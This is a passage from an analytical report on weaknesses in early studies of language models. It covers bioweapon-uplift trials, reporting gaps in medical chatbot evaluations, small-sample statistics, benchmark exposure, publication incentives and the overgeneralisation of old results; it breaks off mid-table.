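The British government's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. The finding about protocols does not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, because writing a workable protocol is different from carrying it out. The claim about laboratory tasks, which comes from the institute's internal studies, is harder to reconcile with those results.

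Chan and colleagues conclude that current models provide uplift mainly on digital tasks and that laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier. They also warn against comparing the size of the effect across studies that measure such different things. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Its evidence includes examples of what models can explain. Such examples can show that the information is accurate, but showing how many people could use it requires a trial.

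The laboratory trial is also already out of date, since its newest models are from August 2025. Its participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### New comparisons in 2026

Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known biological or chemical weapons. As a result, its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up an expert, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The reviewers asked the company for larger trials with people and for independent assessments.

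Developers have also begun to compare new models with other models. The summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in one of the model's trials, in April 2026, protocols written with its help averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection treated it as only one piece of evidence.

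Comparing a new model with an existing one is sensible when deciding whether to release the new one, because an attacker could already use the older model. But the comparison does not show how much either model adds to an internet search, and small increases can accumulate. If each of five successive models made users 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, users of the fifth would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed as at the start, but a small trial would probably not detect any single increase.

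## How common the weaknesses were

Several teams, mostly in medicine, have checked every paper in a defined set against the same checklist. They found that most papers left out basic details and that many tests were very small. Reviews like these are needed to show how common such faults were, because famous studies attract more critics than ordinary ones.

### Health advice up to October 2023

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) examined 137 studies of how well chatbots summarise medical evidence or give health advice, 135 of which tested ChatGPT. Its search dates from 27 October 2023, so nearly all the studies belong to the first wave.

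| What the researchers did or reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the model version in full | 1 | 0.7% |
| Gave the date of their questions | 54 | 39% |
| Published all their prompts | 93 | 68% |
| Published all the chatbot's replies | 65 | 47% |
| Graded replies themselves without citing a source | 89 | 65% |
| Graded replies against clinical guidelines | 21 | 15% |
| Blinded the graders | 16 | 12% |
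| Calculated how large a sample they needed | 3 | 2% |

Fifty-nine studies reported whether they had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which does not identify the exact version. Another 36 described none of the model's characteristics.

The grading figures matter more for the results. When investigators grade replies without citing a source, a high score means they agreed with the chatbot. They may well have been right, since most were specialists, but another team cannot apply the same standard. One of the 89 is the small study of vaccination myths, in which one rater found GPT-4 significantly better than GPT-3.5 and the other did not.

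Some of the counts look slightly wrong. Huo and colleagues report that no study put replies in random order for grading, yet their set includes the Reddit comparison by Ayers and colleagues, which did. The Japanese study of diagnosis lists, which called its system "ChatGPT-3", is also in the set and gave the exact version, so at least two studies should probably be counted as doing so. For sample-size calculations, Huo and colleagues give a total of three but cite five papers. They also write in their discussion that authors rarely shared their prompts, although two-thirds did. Correcting these errors would hardly change the findings, because even two studies with exact versions would be under 2% of the 137.

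### Unequal comparisons and exposed test questions

Researchers who specialise in language technology left out many of the same details. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) found 212 papers from ChatGPT's first ten months that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of which 70 had passed peer review and 142 were preprints. The model version was identifiable in 29 of the peer-reviewed papers (41%) and 33 of the preprints (23%), even though Balloccu and colleagues generally accepted the dates of tests run through the web interface as enough to identify it.

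They also checked whether each paper compared ChatGPT with an openly available model or an older method. Half of the preprints and 43% of the peer-reviewed papers did not. Another 38% of the preprints and 49% of the peer-reviewed papers did, but tested the systems on different amounts of data, typically giving ChatGPT a random sample of a benchmark (a standard collection of test items) and the other systems all of it. At most 23 of the 212 papers, or 11%, therefore compared the systems on equal terms.

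A random sample does not favour either side on average. But many papers tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 items, and with so few, chance can easily produce a larger gap than the one a paper reports. Some authors also put the size of the full benchmark in a prominent table but gave the much smaller number of items they used in a footnote or an appendix.

Ninety of the papers (42%) that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed used ChatGPT through its web page. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train models on what people typed there, but from March 2023 it excluded data sent through the API. The reviewers found no sign that any of the researchers using the web page had opted out. They estimated that these papers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets to possible use in training.

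That total is a rough estimate, equal to about 52,000 items per paper. This is far more than anyone would type by hand, although many authors used unofficial programs that automated the web page. When a paper did not mention sampling, the reviewers assumed that its authors had sent the whole dataset, which could make the estimate too high. But the reviewers counted only published work, and other researchers may have exposed more data.

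The review also contains no evidence that OpenAI trained on the exposed items, only that it could have. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved on a benchmark after researchers had already tested it on that benchmark. Training on those items would explain this, but so would the model getting better in general.

Many older public benchmarks may have been in the models' original training data. If OpenAI also trained on what researchers typed into ChatGPT, a question entered in January could have raised the scores of models trained afterwards, though not of the model that answered it. Writing new questions after a model's training cutoff would therefore protect a test only until someone entered them on the web page. The risk is greatest when researchers include the answers, as some did when they gave ChatGPT worked examples or asked it to grade other systems.

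Software engineers have become more open about such problems. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 papers from the field's leading conference, many of them on models other than ChatGPT. The share that discussed contamination as a threat to their results rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, and the share that reported the settings used to generate answers rose from 31% to 58%. But the share that compared a language model with any other kind of method fell from 84% to 57%.

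### What ten or twenty questions can show

At least a quarter of the 4,609 clinical studies covered by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, had a sample size below 30. The uncertainty in such a small test is easy to calculate. If a chatbot answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small samples, runs between the two values of

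(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The four scores below are all about 70%.

| Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 46 of 66 | 58% to 79% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |

A score of 70% on 20 questions is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to about 83%. If the pass mark is 60%, only the 200-question test gives good evidence of a pass. Halving the width of this range takes roughly four times as many questions.

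Comparisons need even more data. Suppose one chatbot gets 5 of 10 questions right and another gets 9. For this gap of 40 percentage points, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14. This means that if chance alone decided how the 14 right answers fell between the two chatbots, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. The weaker chatbot would have to score 3 or lower for the difference to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With twice as many questions, the same percentages (10 and 18 out of 20) would give a p-value of about 0.01.

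Giving both chatbots the same ten questions and comparing them question by question hardly helps. With scores of 5 and 9, the p-value would be 0.125 even if the weaker chatbot never beat the stronger one.

The review by Balloccu and colleagues suggests too low a threshold for statistical significance in small samples. It says that with ten examples, a difference of more than 30 percentage points should be significant, but scores of 3 and 7 out of 10 differ by 40 points and give a p-value of 0.18.

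Small tests can also make results appear to disagree when the chatbot's accuracy is the same. If 100 teams each asked 20 questions of a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, on average about five teams would report a score of 50% or lower, and three or four would report 90% or higher. Readers might attribute the differences to the specialty, the language or the prompt, when the teams had only drawn different questions. With 200 questions each, scores that far from 70% would almost never occur.

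Repeating the questions does not solve this problem. Asking 20 questions five times produces 100 replies and shows how much the replies vary, but it still tests only 20 questions. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. If the investigators chose unusually easy questions, adding more like them would make the estimate of performance more precise, but it would still be too high.

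### An average accuracy of 56%

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Medical Responses*, reviewed 60 studies published between January and May 2023. Of the studies that reported how many questions they asked, half used 66 or fewer. The team could combine only 17 studies, all of which used objective questions and reported the number of correct answers. The pooled accuracy was 56% (95% confidence interval 51% to 60%).

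The interval is narrow because it describes the average across studies, not the score ChatGPT would get on a particular test. Accuracies reported in the literature ranged from 36% to 90%. The team estimated that 87% of the variation between the 17 studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error. The studies used different questions and different versions of the chatbot, so the score for any one test or version may not have been near 56%.

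On licensing exams, GPT-3.5 averaged 58% and GPT-4 averaged 81%. Pooling results from the two models can mislead because the average depends on how many studies tested each one. Nine studies of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4 would give about 60%, while five of each would give about 70%, a difference that would look like progress although neither model had changed.

Wei and colleagues could not fully separate the versions because 20 of the 60 studies gave neither a version nor a date, and another 16 gave only a date. In 29 studies, the researchers did not say whether they had repeated their questions, and in 41 they did not say whether they had opened a new chat for each one. None reported using the API.

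The team found higher accuracy in internal medicine (63%) than in surgery (49%), and suggested this was because surgery depends more on manual skill and touch. That is unlikely, since the studies used written multiple-choice questions, which test neither. The surgical questions may have been harder.

The review's quality ratings look surprisingly good given these gaps. Wei and colleagues rated all 60 studies at low risk of bias for "flow and timing", and 57 at low risk for their reference standard. They had adapted a tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests because nothing suitable existed for language models. A developer can change a language model partway through a study without changing its name, which is not usually a concern with a diagnostic test such as a blood test.

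*Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, a review from October 2026, concludes that models have improved but that differences in datasets, prompts and versions still limit comparisons between studies.

### Leading journals and later papers

These gaps also appeared in highly cited journals. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covered 159 studies published by June 2024, all in journals in the top tenth of their specialty by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reported similar counts for 246 radiology papers published by the end of 2024.

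| | Huo and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 137 on health advice | 159 in leading journals | 246 in radiology |
| Gave the model version | 1% | 97% | 28% |
| Gave the date of the test | 39% | 51% | 36% |
| Gave the full prompts | 68% | 49% | 41% |

The counts in the first row depend heavily on their definitions, and leading journals were probably not a hundred times better at identifying models. Ko and colleagues seem to have accepted a name such as "GPT-4" as a version, while Huo and colleagues wanted a full description and Suh and colleagues wanted the exact version. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the problem had been solved. The dates are easier to compare, and leading journals did only moderately better on them.

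Papers in leading journals also reported little about chance and contamination. Only 15% of the 159 papers clearly explained how the researchers dealt with random variation in the replies, and 84% did not report how many times the researchers asked each question. Only 13% reported whether any test data had been used to train the model or refine the prompts. This was partly because researchers testing a closed model could not know for certain what its training data contained, although they could have stated that they did not know.

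Suh and colleagues found no improvement over time. They compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when one of the first reporting checklists for language models came out. The share of papers that reported their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%, and no other reporting item changed significantly. This comparison is a weak test of the checklist, since many papers published in the following five months must have been finished before it appeared. But it does show that experience alone had not fixed the problem by the end of 2024.

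Blinding also remained uncommon in some fields. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, from February 2026, found no blinding in 24 of 31 studies and no comparison with experts in 12. In most of the studies, researchers asked each question only once.

The largest count comes from Chen and colleagues, who used language models to help sort the 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

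| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Of the studies with real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, or 0.4% of the total. Such trials are best suited to showing whether using a model changes patient outcomes. A few good trials can answer a specific question, but 19 cannot cover the many specialties and uses that the other papers discuss.

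Chen and colleagues also counted 1,046 direct comparisons between models and people, and the models did better in 33% of them. Some of the other comparisons may have had no clear winner, so people did not necessarily do better in all of them. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Since the figure combines models from several years, it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

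### Poor reporting and wrong results

None of these reviews shows how many studies reached a wrong conclusion. Huo and colleagues counted what the papers reported and did not try to judge the quality of the evidence, because no well-validated tool existed for this kind of study. Some researchers may have blinded their graders or opened a new chat for each question without mentioning it, so the share of studies that took these precautions could be higher than the share that reported them.

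A badly reported result can still be correct. Kung and colleagues did not report which version of ChatGPT they tested or when, but a later test by Microsoft supported their claim that it scored near the pass mark.

The perfect score on MIT's curriculum and the first prime-number result in the drift study were both misleading, even though the researchers had put their data online. Because the data was public, outsiders found the mistakes within days or weeks. A result can be correct even if the paper leaves out details, but if it is wrong, the missing details can keep others from correcting it.

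A missing date seriously weakens a claim that ChatGPT improved, but it hardly affects evidence that ChatGPT once invented a reference.

A small sample can make a score too high or too low, but combining several similar studies reduces the error. Graders who know which replies came from a chatbot may all be biased in the same direction, and combining their studies would then make a biased result look more certain. Unblinded grading is therefore probably more damaging than missing dates, although dates are easier to add.

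### Twenty questions in August 2026

Small tests of this kind are still appearing. On 18 August 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues in Sichuan asked three chatbots 20 questions about pulmonary contusion (a bruised lung) through the chatbots' web pages. They asked each chatbot each question once, which gave them 60 replies. They published the results on 3 November in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (2026).

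The reporting is much better than in most first-wave papers. Xu and colleagues followed a checklist for chatbot studies, named the three models (GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.1), published the questions word for word and opened a new conversation for each. They removed the chatbots' names and shuffled the replies before physicians graded them. They disclosed that one rater had used the wrong scale and that a third physician redid that rater's grading. The final scores are the third physician's alone, and they used another rater's scores to check agreement.

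The physicians found at least one problem, such as an omission or an unsupported statement, in 9 of ChatGPT's 20 replies, 9 of DeepSeek's and 18 of Doubao's. The Wilson intervals are 26% to 66% for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 70% to 97% for Doubao. Twenty questions were therefore enough to show that Doubao did worse on this set, but not that ChatGPT and DeepSeek were equally good, because their true rates could differ considerably.

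Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the sample was small, that a single reply may not represent what a model usually says, and that a later update could change the results. They had no replies from clinicians for comparison, and they did not directly assess clinical safety. Their conclusion describes the study as an assessment of "response characteristics rather than of clinical effectiveness", a more modest claim than many papers made in 2023.

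The team also turned off web search and reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This made the conditions more uniform, but the scores may understate what the three products could do for a patient who left those features on.

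## Why so many weak studies were published

Many of the faults in the early studies would have been easy to avoid. Writing down the date of a test takes one line, and a spreadsheet can shuffle replies before anyone grades them. A likely explanation is that authors and journals gained more from publishing quickly than from testing carefully, but researchers have measured only parts of this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. It criticises the field's incentives and reporting norms but does not investigate why researchers made the choices they did.

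### Six papers in December, 88 in March

Gödde and colleagues (2023), in *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 6 papers on ChatGPT from December 2022, 16 from January 2023, 68 from February and 88 from March. When their review came out that November, they put the total for 2023 so far at more than 1,250. Egger, Sallam and colleagues (2024), in *Medical ChatGPT*, counted over 2,700 by March 2024.

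Most of the early papers were not studies. Of the 160 that Gödde's team evaluated, 77 were editorials or letters, 43 were essays and 21 were studies. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research* (Barrington, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) and *The scholarly footprint of ChatGPT*, which covered all fields, found a larger share of original research. Both counts ran a few months longer, but they also searched different databases.

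| Count | Period | Papers | Original research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödde | December 2022 to March 2023 | 160 | 13% |
| Barrington and colleagues | January to June 2023 | 267 | 30% |
| *The scholarly footprint of ChatGPT* | November 2022 to early June 2023 | 533 | 37% |

The papers in the first count took an average of 16 days to publish, far less than is usual in biomedical journals. This does not show that journals rushed experiments into print, because only 53 of the 160 papers gave the dates needed to calculate this, and short opinion pieces are quick to edit.

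Gödde's team also compared the weekly counts of ChatGPT papers with those of COVID-19 papers in early 2020. In the first four weeks there were 15 papers on ChatGPT and 14 on COVID-19. After that, the number of COVID-19 papers grew much faster.

### A cheap test for any specialty

ChatGPT was free, and researchers could take their questions from existing exams and question banks. In one case, two people typed in 2,576 questions on ear, nose and throat medicine in three days. Such tests also often needed no ethical approval, unlike randomised trials.

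Most of the clinical studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed used exam-style tasks or simulated scenarios, which fits this explanation. However, researchers might also have started with exams because they considered them a sensible first check on a new tool, and no one seems to have asked them why they chose exams.

The design was also easy to repeat. *Large Language Models in Dental Licensing Examinations* set out to review one narrow topic, and its search turned up 238 papers on chatbots and health exams:

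| Kind of exam | Papers |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties | 137 |
| Medical licensing | 46 |
| Other medical exams, such as university finals | 25 |
| Dentistry | 18 |
| Nursing | 6 |
| Pharmacy | 6 |

Single specialties show the same pattern. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* found 60 papers. All of them tested ChatGPT, and only five also tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Researchers used standardised exam-style questions in 31 of the papers and common patient questions or clinical scenarios in 22.

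Some of this repetition was useful, because a chatbot that does well in general medicine may do badly in orthopaedics. But exam scores cannot show whether a chatbot helps orthopaedic surgeons treat patients, however many studies report them.

### Citations and careers

A few papers on ChatGPT attracted a lot of attention, but most did not. The 267 papers that Barrington and colleagues examined had 1,975 citations in total, an average of 7.5 and a median of one. The 20 most-cited papers averaged 60 citations each, or about 61% of the total. Gilson and colleagues' study of ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam had the most, with 147.

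Publishing early seems to have helped papers get cited. Fourteen of the 20 most-cited papers came out in February and March 2023, although the monthly counts imply that only about a quarter of all the papers did. These early papers had more time to collect citations and few competitors when other authors needed something to cite. Papers could also be highly cited without testing ChatGPT. Barrington and colleagues found that editorials and letters were the most common type in the top 20, although they write that the most-cited papers were those that put ChatGPT to the test.

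Journals may have benefited too. *Bibliometric analysis of ChatGPT in medicine* covers 786 documents from January to September 2023 and finds that *Cureus*, which ran a special issue on ChatGPT, published 11.8% of them and *Annals of Biomedical Engineering* published 8.3%. *Cureus* also published seven of the 100 most-cited papers in *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, more than any other journal, despite its low impact factor of 1.1.

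Impact factors give editors a reason to favor short, topical pieces. A journal's impact factor is its recent citations divided by its number of articles. The calculation includes citations to letters and editorials but doesn't count those pieces as articles, so a much-cited letter can only raise the result. This incentive is known, but none of these counts shows that editors accepted chatbot papers because of it.

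The evidence that career pressure contributed is weaker still. Barrington and colleagues describe a "publication race" among American medical students, who need long publication lists to get training posts in plastic surgery and neurosurgery. Plastic surgery did have the most ChatGPT papers of any surgical specialty, with 18, but neurosurgery had only four. Barrington and colleagues were also mainly worried that students would use ChatGPT to write more papers, not that they would publish tests of it. In Gödde's set of papers, the first authors were often experienced, with a median of five first-author papers in the previous three years.

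It is also unclear whether journals favoured striking results. Early authors had mixed views of ChatGPT. Gödde's team collected 408 comments on it from the 160 papers, and weaknesses (142) outnumbered strengths (117). But these comments came mostly from opinion pieces, so they provide little evidence of which test results went unpublished.

If authors or editors did prefer high scores, small tests would have made the resulting bias worse. In the earlier example, each team asks 20 questions of a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. About 24% of the teams will get a score of 80% or more by chance. If only those teams publish, the average published score will be 83%, even though every team tested honestly. With 200 questions each, only about one team in a thousand would get a score that high. A preference for low scores would make the published average too low instead.

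### Peer review and preprints

Editorials and letters made up much of the early literature, and journals often publish them without peer review. Original studies usually were reviewed, but the reviewers may not have known much about language models. About half of the first authors in Gödde's set worked in clinical medicine, and medical journals tend to choose reviewers from the authors' own field.

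Some published mistakes suggest that reviewers lacked this knowledge or did not check closely. The paper by Kung and colleagues on the medical licensing exam includes a power calculation that made its scores look much more precise than they were. Barrington and colleagues date GPT-4's release to February 2023 instead of March, and in one passage swap the average impact factor with another journal measure, giving an impossibly high figure of 150.8.

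A shortage of machine-learning expertise cannot fully explain the weak studies. Balloccu and colleagues found missing model versions and unequal comparisons in papers on language technology, where authors and reviewers should have known the risks. Pressure to publish quickly or a lack of agreed standards could have affected both fields.

Many well-known results also spread before peer review. The first licensing exam study, the perfect score on MIT's curriculum and the prime-number result all began as preprints, which are papers that authors post online themselves. The share of preprints varied by field. Two-thirds of the papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed were preprints, but only 5% of those in Gödde's set had appeared on a preprint server. Gödde's set came from PubMed, which mainly covers journals, so it left out most medical papers that never got beyond a preprint.

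Publicity could then influence what other researchers read. *ChatGPT Creates a Review Article* (2023) started with 501 preprints about ChatGPT and selected those with the highest Altmetric scores, which are based on attention in places such as the news and Twitter. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a review article from the selection and called the results "surprisingly promising". Neither posting a preprint nor selecting by Altmetric score involved a check on quality.

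Preprints could also speed up corrections, as with the MIT paper. Journal reviewers might have caught its errors before publication, but if they had missed them, the correction could have taken much longer.

### ChatGPT as an author

For a few weeks, some papers about ChatGPT also listed it as an author. Kung and colleagues did so in a December 2022 preprint. By January 2023, PubMed also listed ChatGPT as an author, according to the American Medical Association.

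Leading journals quickly ruled this out. *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?* quotes *Nature*'s new policy, which said that authors must be accountable for their work and that language models cannot be. *Science* went further and banned text generated by ChatGPT from its papers.

The *Journal of Global Health* announced its ban on 3 February 2023. Marušić (2023) explained in *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts* that a chatbot cannot approve the final manuscript, take responsibility for it or legally sign a statement about conflicts of interest. *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* found that 56 of 162 publishers had public rules on chatbots by December 2023. None of them allowed a chatbot to be a co-author.

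Editors could act quickly when they saw a problem. The *Journal of Global Health* changed its rules nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch. But the early rules covered authorship and the use of chatbots in writing, so a paper could follow all of them and still not say which version of ChatGPT it had tested. One of the first reporting checklists for studies of language models did not appear until July 2024, almost 20 months after the launch.

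### Reviews built on editorials

In a systematic review, researchers try to find all the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine the results. Many readers treat these reviews as the strongest form of evidence. The reviews normally take time to appear because there must first be enough studies to review. But Malik Sallam of the University of Jordan published one on ChatGPT in healthcare on 19 March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's launch. A year later, PubMed labelled 31 papers on ChatGPT as systematic reviews, and Egger and colleagues included 19 of them in their review of reviews.

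The quality of these reviews was generally poor. In *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare*, Iqbal, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) used AMSTAR-2, a standard 16-item checklist, to assess 17 reviews published by early February 2024. They rated 12 as low quality, five as moderate and none as high. The most common fault was that the reviewers did not explain why they had included certain types of study. Other faults were not reporting who had funded the studies, not considering bias when discussing the results, and not explaining why results differed.

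Even these ratings may be too high. At least four of the 17 reviews did not assess the risk of bias in the papers they covered. Under AMSTAR-2, this is normally a critical flaw, and so is ignoring bias when interpreting the results. A review with more than one critical flaw should be rated "critically low", but Iqbal and colleagues gave none of the 17 that rating.

One of the four reviews combined 118 items, including editorials and letters, and its authors used ChatGPT to help analyse the records and write the paper. Reviews like this can make a claim look better supported than it is. If two editorials repeat the result of one exam study, a review that tallies papers will count three in favour, although only one contains evidence.

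*Opportunities, challenges, and future directions of large language models*, a review of medical education, reports that 101 of its 113 articles mentioned possible uses or benefits of ChatGPT. Only 42 articles were original research, so at least 59 of the 101 were not. The reviewers did not assess the quality of their sources. This is common in a scoping review, which maps what people have written about a topic, but it means the figure of 101 measures opinion, not how well ChatGPT works.

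Different reviews also drew on the same papers. One of the 17 covered 58 PubMed papers published up to March 2023. Gödde's team included 160 of the 178 papers that PubMed listed for about the same period, so most of the 58 were probably in both reviews. Anyone who treated the two as independent confirmation would count many of the same editorials twice.

Claims could also grow stronger as they passed from one review to the next. Sallam reviewed 60 items, including editorials and opinion pieces, and concluded that ChatGPT's performance still needed substantial research. Critics said the review did not fully follow PRISMA, the usual reporting rules for systematic reviews. Egger and colleagues, who include Sallam, mention the criticism and Sallam's reply but still write that the review showed "strong evidence" of ChatGPT's promise in healthcare.

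The exam results spread in a similar way. In the introduction to their review, Gödde's team wrote that ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam at the level of a third-year medical student. They cited Gilson and colleagues, who based this claim on the best of four scores.

### The case for publishing quickly

Some weak studies were still worth publishing. Gödde's team argued that the early papers helped make AI safer and identify tasks people could probably use it for safely. The team described ChatGPT at that stage as a tool for exploration rather than for reliable scientific work, and thought even playful tests could reveal faults for developers to fix.

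Invented references are a good example. Bhattacharyya and colleagues published their count of these on 19 May 2023, a month before Judge Castel penalised the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca. Their sample of 115 references was too small to measure the rate of invention precisely, but a doctor needed to check ChatGPT's references whether the true rate was 40% or 55%.

Waiting for better studies would also have left the public more dependent on what companies said about their own products, such as OpenAI's unsourced ranking of GPT-4 on the bar exam. And a slow study risked being out of date by the time it appeared.

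These arguments support quick warnings better than they support quick claims that a chatbot is as good as a professional. An exaggerated warning leads users to waste some time checking references, but a wrong claim of competence may lead patients or clients to follow bad advice.

Researchers could take basic precautions and still publish quickly. The law professors at Minnesota graded ChatGPT's essays blind and reported their results less than two months after its launch.

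## How old results became claims about present AI

Even a careful, quickly published study could mislead readers once newer models came out, because people often repeated its result without saying which model was tested or when. The table shows this in four stages, using a hypothetical exam result.

| Stage | Typical wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section | GPT-3.5 answered 60% of 300 questions correctly in January 2023 | – |
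| Abstract | ChatGPT scored 60%, so AI is not ready for this exam | Model version and date |
| Press report | AI scores 60% on exam | Name of the product |
| Paper citing it in 2026 | AI scores 60% on professional exams | That this was one exam, three years ago |

Each writer who repeats a result may only be shortening what the last one wrote. The first version will always be true, but the last is about systems that none of these writers tested. A checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly distinguishes reports that one model behaved in a certain way at one time from general claims, which include crediting a model with a particular ability.

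### Results that grew as they spread

Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from published business research and asked whether the research had supported each one. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, was right 80% of the time a year later, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*.

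Washington State University titled its press release *AI gets a D*, which presented the result as one about AI, although the paper covered only ChatGPT. The D apparently refers to accuracy after a correction for guessing. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 80% is 60% better than chance. The press release gives 60% for both years, but the other year's score, 76.5%, is only 53% better than chance.

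WCBM's *Study finds ChatGPT answers inaccurate and inconsistent, Washington State University says* reported that in 2024 "the AI answered correctly 76.5% of the time". By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even that year's figure came from an old model. Cicek said similar tests of other AI tools had given comparable results, but the paper does not include those results.

A headline can also misstate what researchers measured. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) announced that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time, but its article explained that only 77 of 176 references were both real and accurate. These figures came from the GPT-4o test on psychiatric topics. In that test, 141 of the references were real, so GPT-4o had invented 35, or 20%. The other errors were in references to real works.

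Scientific papers can stretch results in the same way. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) write in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that within three years of ChatGPT's release, models had "matched or exceeded clinician performance on licensing examinations". One of the three papers they cite for this is a 2023 study of a diagnostic challenge, not a licensing exam. Another is the review by Liu and colleagues, which compared the models with medical students and found that GPT-3.5 usually did worse.

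The clearest policy example is a 2025 US Senate press release on biological risk, which cited the 2023 MIT classroom exercise as evidence of what chatbots "can" do.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* says the Oxford trial of medical advice found that "AI often gave wrong health advice", then notes that the participants used only three models, which were no longer the newest. Its second example is a study of the ethics of using AI for therapy, led by a Brown University researcher. The models in that study included GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT.

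These examples show how a result can change, but not how often this happens. Gringras and Salahshoor measured an earlier step, the wording of abstracts, and did not trace any citations.

### Abstracts about AI in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited contained a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models tested. The 18,574 papers, published from 2022 to early 2026, are on medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and, in many cases, other subjects.

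They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the abstracts, and it put about 42% of them in this group. They also labelled a sample themselves to measure its errors. The model had missed about a quarter of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the specific ones. If the true share is *s*, then

0.42 ≈ 0.75 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*),

which gives *s* ≈ 53%. Their more detailed correction gives 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The judgement is partly subjective. With one author's labels as the standard, the estimate would have been 50.2%, and with the other's it would have been 58.6%.

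In the labelled sample, the share of papers that drew general conclusions rose from 42% of those published between 2022 and 2024 to 60% of those from 2025 and 2026. First-wave papers were therefore probably less likely to generalise than recent ones.

A general conclusion about current AI can be reasonable, for example when a paper tests ten leading models and finds the same fault in all of them. The audit did not separate such papers from those that tested one old model.

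*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) discusses a paper published in April 2026, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as its discussion section acknowledged. Turner praised the study's design and objected only to the breadth of the claim.

Abstracts also leave out settings that can affect a score. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated whether it was on. Among papers whose full text was available, 21.2% did.

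### How far behind the tested models were

To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they calculated

gap = score of the best model available at the time of the test − score of the best model tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points. GPT-4 is 12.63 points above GPT-3.5 on this scale, so the typical paper was behind by slightly less than the difference between those two models. About one paper in six tested the best model available. In 95% of the papers from 2023, the gap was either zero or exactly 12.63, so most of them tested either the leading model or GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available.

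The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on guesses about when the models were tested. Only 746 of the 12,668 papers in this calculation gave a usable test date. For the other 94%, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays.

| How they dated the tests | Median gap |
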